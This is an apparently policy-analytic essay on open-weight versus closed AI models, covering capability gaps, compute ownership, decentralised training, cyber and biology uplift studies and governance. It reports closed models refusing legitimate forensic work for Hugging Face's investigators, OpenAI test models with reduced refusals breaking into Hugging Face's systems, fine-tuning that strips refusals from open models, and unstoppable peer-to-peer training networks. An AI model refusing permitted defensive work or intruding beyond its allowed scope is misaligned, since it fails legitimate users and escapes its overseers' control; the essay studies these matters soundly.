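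*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most optimistic reading. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It finds that this time has halved with each era. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. Moonshot needed 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents.

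This doesn't measure the current gap, because by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the closed developers have usually released better ones. SemiAnalysis also found that OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, down from 213 days in the first. Open developers are copying each breakthrough faster, but breakthroughs and the models that follow them are also coming faster.

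Extrapolations have done badly so far. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, though with a different index from the same company. Doubleword also averaged the gap over 18 benchmarks and found that it had stayed flat at just under five months.

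It is safer to expect open models to lag closed ones by several months, with the gap shrinking at each major open release and growing again afterwards, than to extrapolate from current growth rates. In Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. Nathan Lambert's prediction in March that the gap would widen has not clearly come true, but the gap has not clearly closed either.

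### Models that the laboratories keep to themselves

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Laboratories use new models internally before they release them, and don't release some of them at all. Epoch notes that it can score only models with enough public results, and that the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, which is marked as unreleased and has no score.

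These delays can be long. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would mean about 114 days passed before the public got Fable. Adding that delay to Raschka's 93 days would put the best open model almost seven months behind what Anthropic's own staff could use. This is only a rough estimate, because laboratories don't always wait 114 days to release a model, and open developers also keep new models to themselves for a while.

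Test scores probably also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them more heavily for the public tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, but the firm's analysts still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

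The gap between open models and the frontier is smaller for a customer than for someone worried about a coup. A customer compares an open model with the product on sale, but an investigator who fears that a company's executives are misusing AI has to compare it with whatever AI those executives can use internally, which nobody outside the company can measure.

### When a lag of months matters

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 Decentralization Research Center report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, argues that alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier". Drawing on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, it finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but working alternatives exist everywhere else.

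It is about AI that helps people live fuller and freer lives, and its finding is convincing for that purpose. In one of Mozilla's examples, a farmer's phone can identify a diseased cassava leaf without a signal, and that farmer gains nothing from a model that can do twelve hours of programming. But an app like this doesn't restrain anyone's power. Rival AI can do that in four ways, by letting people switch supplier, defend themselves, watch officials and companies, or bargain. Lagging behind the frontier weakens some of these more than others.

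A customer who wants to switch needs only a model that can do the job. According to Mozilla, open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours, which covers most of what customers ask for. Many customers already use open models. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights. Mozilla estimated in July that open models accounted for about a third of all AI use but only 4 percent of the revenue. But a company that relied on Fable 5 for long, difficult work in June would have had no equal replacement.

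Moving to an open model is also harder than its test scores suggest. Mozilla surveyed developers and found that projects built on open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach live use than those built on closed ones. Only 17 percent of developers complained that the models weren't good enough. More cited computing costs (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent) or maintenance (24 percent). An organisation that wants to be able to switch in an emergency has to set up its alternative beforehand.

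The further open models fall behind the frontier, the more a frontier company can charge. Suppose a frontier model is worth €1 million a year to a hospital group, while an open model would be worth €800,000 and cost €300,000 to run. The open model would leave the group €500,000 better off, so the group will pay at most €500,000 for the frontier model. If the open model falls behind until it is worth only €500,000 at the same running cost, the frontier company can charge up to €800,000. A second-best model therefore gives the buyer some bargaining power, and more as it improves. But it gives hardly any to a buyer who needs the strongest model, such as an army that expects its enemy to have it.

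Auditors who watch the powerful can tolerate a lag behind the frontier because they mostly examine the past. An audit office that checks last year's contracts with a model three months behind the frontier has better AI than the ministry had when it signed them. DeepSeek scores poorly at searching a million tokens, but the office can split an archive into smaller pieces, at the risk of missing connections between them. A lag becomes serious when the auditor has to examine a frontier system itself, for example to search it for a secret loyalty.

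A lag behind the frontier matters most in defence against an active opponent. An intruder using this month's model will often find flaws that a defender's six-month-old model cannot. But many defenders can use closed models as strong as the attacker's instead of relying on open ones, provided the developer lets them and the model doesn't refuse the work.

How much a given lag matters also depends on the speed of progress. While the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, an open model 4.4 months behind can handle tasks a bit more than half as long. If that length doubled every two months, the same lag would limit the open model to tasks less than a quarter as long. An open model could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still lose most of its usefulness as a check.

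### Who owns the chips

Even an open model that matched the frontier would favour whoever owns the most chips, as Amodei argued in August, and a few companies own most of them. According to Epoch AI's data from around the start of 2026, the largest American cloud and internet companies owned more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter.

That share is unlikely to fall soon. The big cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, and demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Galbraith expected buyers to lose their power in this kind of shortage.

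Moonshot built one of the best models in the world but had too few chips of its own, so it depended on other companies' chips to get the model to users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), which let other companies host the model on their own machines.

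Many institutions could afford to run a single copy, though. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would hold the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 and leave room for the text it is processing. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1,150 a day, or $420,000 a year. A parliament could easily afford this, and a newspaper could rent the chips for a week-long investigation for about $8,000.

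Running more copies of a model costs more. Lambert estimates that a very large model might cost $100,000 a day to run. That would pay for nearly ninety such installations, enough to serve many people at once. Those who can't afford even one have to use a weaker model. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

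An investigator often would not need a whole installation. AISI paid about $85 for an attack run of 100 million tokens with a closed Claude model. It estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices. Much of such a run is the model rereading its own earlier steps, which providers usually bill at a discount. Reading 100 million tokens of new documents would therefore cost more, but probably hundreds of dollars rather than many thousands. At those prices, a shortage of chips would not stop an investigator from using a model to read a ministry's files.

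The larger worry is who owns the chips the investigator would rent. In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in AI. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power.

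Widder and colleagues examine what goes into an AI system. Besides the model, it needs data, the labour of people who label and correct that data, software frameworks for building models, and computing power. A few large companies dominate most of these. The two leading frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders build on a company's open model, they get used to its tools, and the company can use their improvements in its own products without paying for them. Widder and colleagues accept that open models have real benefits, because people can inspect, reuse and extend them. They object to the claim that open models make the industry democratic, a claim they say large companies use to win favourable rules.

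Much of what has happened since fits their argument. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Amazon published Ergo after its closed models had disappointed, and it owns the largest cloud business, so it can earn money whenever a customer hosts an open model there. A newspaper that rented sixteen chips from Amazon to investigate Amazon would depend on the company it was investigating.

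But their argument is weaker on who can withdraw access. Most companies that publish the strongest open models are now Chinese developers without a dominant cloud business, and customers can choose among hosts. One specialist host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Fireworks still needs Nvidia's chips, and a government could give orders to every host in its territory. But that government would have to reach many companies, whereas in June one letter to Anthropic was enough.

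### Training over the internet

Some developers want to escape this dependence by training models on chips that belong to many people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this approach decentralised training: a community contributes the computing and nobody is in overall control. The paper distinguishes it from distributed training, which large companies already use, where one organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The Oxford plan for middle powers to pool their supercomputers would work in much the same way as distributed training.

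Both have to divide the work of training among sites. They do this through data parallelism, in which each site takes a full copy of the model and a different portion of the training text. Each site processes a small batch of its text and calculates how every weight in its copy should change. The sites then exchange these changes, average them, and apply the average, so that all copies are identical again before the next batch.

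The exchange makes ordinary internet links impractical. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, produces 200 gigabytes of changes. That is 1,600 gigabits, so a one-gigabit-per-second connection needs about 27 minutes to send them once. If the batch took ten seconds to process, the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Inside a data centre, a 400-gigabit-per-second link would send the changes in four seconds.

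In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes the exchange much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for several hundred steps, then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with to get the net change. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model, carrying forward part of the previous update to keep the direction steady. Every site then downloads the new version and starts again.

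With 500 steps of ten seconds between exchanges, each site computes for 83 minutes and then spends 27 minutes sending, so the chips are idle about a quarter of the time. Compressing the data by rounding each number from 16 bits to four cuts the transfer to under seven minutes and idle time to about 7 percent. Newer versions send only the largest changes, or send some of the data while training continues.

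The longer the sites wait to average their copies of the model, the more the copies drift apart, and an average of very different copies can be worse than any of them. Each site must also have enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers that training keeps for every weight. For a model of 100 billion weights, this can exceed a terabyte, far more than a gaming computer has. Participants could instead hold one slice of the model each, but slices have to exchange data constantly, and Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether that communication can be reduced in a similar way.

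### How large the runs have been

INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect finished in late 2024, has 10 billion weights. Thirty contributors supplied the chips. Up to 14 servers on three continents worked at once, exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. After fine-tuning, the model answered about 50 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023 scored about 47 percent with 7 billion weights and 54 percent with 13 billion. Kryś and colleagues note that models trained this way did worse than others of their size, but that the developers mainly wanted to prove the method worked.

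*Covenant-72B* describes a much bigger run, which ended in March 2026. Participants could join without permission, and together they trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored about 67 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Apertus 1.5, which is about the same size, scores 76.5 percent in its developers' tests. Around twenty participants contributed at a time, each using a server with eight powerful, expensive data-centre chips rather than a home computer.

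A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used twelve times as many operations for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, that xAI used about a thousand times as many for Grok 4 as Covenant-72B took. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the newest frontier models probably used even more.

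In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would gain a factor of four each year and close a thousandfold gap in about five years.

The two runs above suggest a slower pace. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and came roughly 16 months later, which is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence, but much of the earlier growth came from very small projects growing into small ones, which is easier than finding thousands of expensive chips.

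Volunteers can in principle supply a lot of hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's own computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Kryś and colleagues cite it as a sign of the possible scale, but warn that AI training is a very different kind of work. They also expect large companies to stay ahead, because any method that helps a volunteer network will also help a company with several data centres.

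Decentralised projects may do better at improving existing models. Much of the training that makes a basic model useful consists of letting it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and separate machines can generate those attempts with little communication. Developers still have strong reasons to use a single site for this work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 (November 2025), for example, is based on an open-weight Chinese model that the company trained further on one cluster of 512 chips.

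For now, a decentralised network could keep an open model useful for a while if the model's developer stopped publishing new ones, but it couldn't replace a developer like Moonshot.

### A model with no off switch

If the method scales, it will weaken several ways of governing AI. Someone who downloads a large open model usually still runs it in a data centre, where a government can find the owner and order a shutdown. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly with one another, check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and carry on when some drop out. Nobody could switch off such a network, and it would be hard to say who was responsible for any harm it did. Kryś and colleagues found no project that had fully built one by mid-2025, but several were aiming to.

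That would protect a model from the kind of order that took Fable 5 offline, even if criminals were using the model or it behaved dangerously on its own. Buterin's proposed liability rules would also be hard to apply, since they require an identifiable user, developer or host who can pay.

Kryś and colleagues also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among cloud companies to avoid attention. Some laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could split a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations among four cloud companies, so that each saw less than 10²⁵. The companies might detect this by comparing how much data their customers send and where they send it, but they would have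 to share that information with one another. If training requires data exchanges only every 38 minutes, they leave few traces, and a developer could space them out further or make them irregular.

The paper recommends better checks on who rents large amounts of computing power, monitoring of workloads, and research into mechanisms built into chips. It doesn't call for a ban on decentralised training, which could also let hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over their private data. According to the paper, governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and defences improve. Export controls would still work either way, because decentralised training methods reduce the communication that training needs but not the number of chips.

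## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers

Both a hospital's security team and the criminals who want to break into its systems can download a strong open model. Whether this makes the hospital safer depends on the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers over defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win.

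Hendrycks and colleagues would spread technologies that favour defence as widely as possible, and hold back those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This rule, like Buterin's similar principle, is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which way AI shifts the balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead.

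### Why software and biology differ

A software company can often fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding such flaws, this can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose an attacker and a defender separately search a program for flaws with the same AI model, so they have the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. Wherever users install the repairs, the attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender missed.

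| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws where users install every repair | Usable flaws where users install none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Users who keep their software up to date are most at risk from a moderately capable model, and a very good one leaves attackers almost nothing to exploit. The risk to users who never update grows with every improvement in the model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about this second group, which it calls trailing-edge organisations. A published patch can even help their attackers by showing where the flaw was.

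Amodei's main worry about open weights is that nobody can repair people's bodies this quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a cure, and that many viruses still have no cure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

A biological attack is much harder to carry out than a cyberattack. A hacker needs little more than a computer, while making a pathogen takes a laboratory, living cells, the right materials and some practical skill. Each of these requirements gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example when a company that sells DNA checks an order. But a biological attack could do far more harm before anyone could stop it, whereas the damage from a software attack can mostly be repaired.

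Operators of power stations and water systems can't always shut them down to install a fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the operators overlooked.

### Many holders or a few

The basic worry about wide access is that small risks add up across many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people hold a dangerous model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Now suppose only five organisations hold the model, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Each organisation is ten thousand times as likely to cause one as each of the million people, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent.

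The calculation leaves out defences, which could reverse the result. If software repairs, air filters and checks on DNA orders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the million holders would cause a catastrophe in only about 1 percent of years. This is roughly the hope behind d/acc. The same defences might do much less against the five holders, especially if one of them were a government that could order the defences switched off.

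It also assumes that the holders' chances are independent, but the same obstacle may stop all of them. Suppose the model is equally likely to be useless for an attack or to make each person twice as dangerous as first assumed. The average risk per person is unchanged, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 to 43 percent, because half the time nobody can succeed. Dependence among the five holders could be more dangerous. If they all answered to one government, it could order them to use every copy of the model for the same purpose, and nobody with a comparable model would be left to resist.

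Catastrophes also differ in severity. A 5 percent yearly chance that someone permanently ends democratic government may well be worse than a 63 percent chance of a cyberattack from which a country recovers in a month, but it would not be worse than a 63 percent chance of a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. Wide access might also reduce the 1 percent figure, since a leader who expects capable resistance has less reason to attempt a takeover.

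Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers depends largely on how much a model helps an individual attacker and how well defenders can use the same model.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test models. They decided to have AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events to work out which systems the intruder had reached, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

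The investigators first tried frontier models through the developers' commercial services. Their agents had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

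The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. According to Hugging Face, AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

The open model was good enough for this even though it was weaker than the attacking models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The attacking models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model, according to OpenAI (2026).

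The case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a real defender, and that the defender can use an open model instead. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives Hugging Face use of its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if a closed developer had given it such access beforehand. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

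Trusted access, though, makes defenders depend on the company that grants it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. If it had relied entirely on OpenAI's models, it would have needed the cooperation of the company whose test had gone wrong.

The incident also provides little evidence about how much open models help attackers, since the intruders were closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for the test. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in, and it would have denied the investigators the model they used. But someone else could use GLM-5.2 to attack a company much less prepared than Hugging Face, which specialises in open models and had the staff and chips to run one. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. This is sensible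 advice for a bank, but a small town's water company would struggle to follow it.

### What testers found in open models

A developer can estimate the danger of publishing a model's weights by first trying to make the model as harmful as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch. They trained versions of the model that no longer refused requests, one specialised in dangerous biology and another in hacking.

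The specialised version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The specialised version was about as good as the best existing open models, or slightly better. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints.

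These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training. They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what is already available. If each new open model were 5 percent more dangerous than the last, each increase would look small, but fifteen releases would double the danger.

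Government tests suggest that small gains in capability can add up quickly. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI released their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used the same 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had given GLM-5.2. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

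Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

They also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. In this test, a model receives the flaw and its repair and must build the most powerful attack it can. Since a repair already exists, a high score mainly indicates danger to people who haven't updated their software. The most serious outcome is that the model runs code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

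Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to build attacks in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose. A model that will work with attack code is useful to investigators like those at Hugging Face, but it is just as useful to criminals who hide their purpose.

Like Lambert, AISI sees open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The strongest closed models can already turn about half of the V8 flaws into complete attacks. Defenders therefore have to assume that open models will soon be able to do the same, and persuade people to install the fixes before then.

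### Biology at the screen and in the laboratory

Testers can run hacking tests on computers, where real hacking happens, but they can't fully measure biological risk without people and a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: giving the model automated questions and tasks, having experts try to misuse it, and running trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't. It finds these methods immature and notes that testers often reveal too little about them for outsiders to check or compare the results. Testers withhold some details deliberately to avoid publishing dangerous information.

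The largest effects come from trials that used computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience various difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The participants with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

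Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Open weights therefore add less danger than it first appears, because closed models also provided some of the same information. That is not reassuring, and developers may have strengthened their safeguards since.

In the laboratory, the advantage almost disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of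 tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with AI got further through most of the steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

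The trial used closed models, but the researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests. The participants therefore had roughly the help that an unrestricted open model of the same ability would give, and open models have since caught up with that generation of closed models.

Two newer analyses from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, are less reassuring. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined the trial participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the novices' only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia and colleagues argue from their laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs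 only basic skills. Neither analysis shows that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed, and only a new trial could establish that.

Better laboratory performance would not lead directly to attacks, because an attacker must still want to cause an outbreak, get the materials and avoid being caught. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in performance.

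*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studies planning instead. With a model's help, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists judged them. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show how many would have worked. If a model gives too much help, the paper recommends that the developer add safeguards and test again before a broad release. For an open-weight model, those safeguards must still work after people download it.

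### Making released models safer

Few safeguards survive once a model's weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that people have published thousands of open models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, and that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model. Developers can at best make this laborious enough that most attackers give up.

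The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, longer than the other safeguards the paper reviewed did. According to Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

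Three hundred million tokens is a modest amount for a well-funded attacker. The developers of Apertus trained it on 50,000 times as many. A user can also give a filtered model documents that contain the missing knowledge.

Results elsewhere are mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability, perhaps because it could learn enough from the other half. Some developers have also excluded sensitive data when training models on genetic sequences rather than text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that users may still be able to recover the capabilities this was meant to prevent. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology did this with one such model,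 helped by an AI coding agent. Safeguards that work mainly because bypassing them takes skilled labour will weaken as AI agents take over that labour.

With modular training, a related idea, a developer would train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part, remove that part before publishing the weights, and keep the complete version for approved researchers. Vaccine scientists would still have a useful tool that they might lose with filtering. But as with a filtered model, an attacker could try to train the missing knowledge back into the published version.

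Both methods suit biology better than hacking. Most language model users don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. But defenders need to know how attacks on software work, and a model without that knowledge would have been little use to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

Developers can also release a model in stages, first as a service they control and later as weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after the service, which gave the British and American institutes time to test the model, but neither had the power to delay the weights. A longer gap would give defenders more time to repair software, though probably not enough to prepare for a biological threat.

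### Which side the evidence favours

In cyber security, the evidence suggests that wide access helps defenders more than attackers if the defenders install patches quickly. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models first reached the internet through a software flaw, which the software's maker had fixed by 29 July, less than three weeks after the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Open models can also do forensic work that closed ones refuse to do. But this evidence consists of one well-documented case and a theoretical argument, and no study has compared the attacks that open models enable with those they help prevent. Wide access seems to help attackers more when organisations update slowly or not at all, and this advantage will grow as open models become able to complete attacks that only closed ones can complete now.

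Biology fairly clearly favours attackers, because cures and vaccines will remain slow compared with the spread of a disease. It is far less clear how much today's open models add to the danger. The best laboratory trial found that the models of 2025 gave little help, and nobody has published an equally rigorous trial of their successors. Because a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to keep specialised knowledge of pathogens out of open models without waiting for such a trial, and to control the materials an attacker would need whichever model they use.

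The evidence of harm is firmest for synthetic sexual abuse images of children, which the debate about catastrophes tends to overlook. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making these images. Defenders have no fix to distribute against this harm, and wide access to the same models does not help the victims.

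## Who may run a counterweight, and how its parts cooperate

A newspaper doesn't need voters' permission to use an open model to examine a ministry's contracts, because it can only publish what it finds. Someone who can halt a training run, or release a model that nobody can withdraw, makes decisions for other people and needs a much stronger claim to that authority.

Such a claim can rest on four things. The people affected may have consented, for example by voting or joining. Those in charge may be accountable, required to explain themselves to someone who can penalise them. They may act legally, under rules that a court can apply. And others may be able to remove and replace them without their cooperation.

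| Holder | Consent | Accountability | Legality | Openness to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that releases weights | From people who download the model, but not from others it affects | To shareholders and sometimes courts | Usually clear | Users can leave, but nobody can recall the weights |
| A public agency | From voters, indirectly | To ministers, legislators and auditors | Strong where a statute sets its powers | Through elections or new laws |
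| A volunteer or token-governed network | From members | Often to nobody outside | Unclear if no legal entity runs it | Members can leave, but outsiders can do little |
| A foreign state's firms | From users only | To investors and their own government | Mostly under foreign law | Users can switch, but have no say in who runs the firm |

The main difficulty for a company that releases model weights is getting consent from the people the release could harm. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days this autumn, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks' customers never agreed to DeepSeek's decision to publish the model.

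Relying on companies also requires a good deal of trust. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay against extreme concentration of power over AI. Masnick, writing on the Techdirt blog, agreed with him about decentralisation but called him the last person to trust to deliver it. Trust matters much more for Meta's next model than for one people have already downloaded, which keeps working whatever Meta decides.

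In theory, a public agency has the best claim to run a counterweight, but it is accountable to voters in only one country, and the ministers it answers to may be the people it ought to restrain. Independent boards and published weights reduce the second problem, but foreigners who use the agency's model still have no vote.

### Control in token-governed networks

A network that nobody owns seems to avoid control by either a chief executive or a minister. Many such networks are run as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members manage shared money or software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Members usually get one vote per token, can buy more tokens, and can delegate their votes to someone else.

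In practice, a few people hold most of the votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 54 DAOs and had delegate data for 52. The largest delegate held a median of 41.6 percent of the delegated votes, and the five largest held 88.7 percent. The median number of delegates needed for a majority was two.

The paper also adds up the squares of the delegates' shares of the vote, a standard measure of concentration. The median DAO scored 0.252, so its voting power was about as concentrated as if four delegates each had a quarter of the votes (4 × 0.25² = 0.25), however many people held tokens. The DAOs ranged from the equivalent of about 42 equal delegates to a single delegate with every vote. These figures show who could control a DAO, but not whether the largest delegates actually work together.

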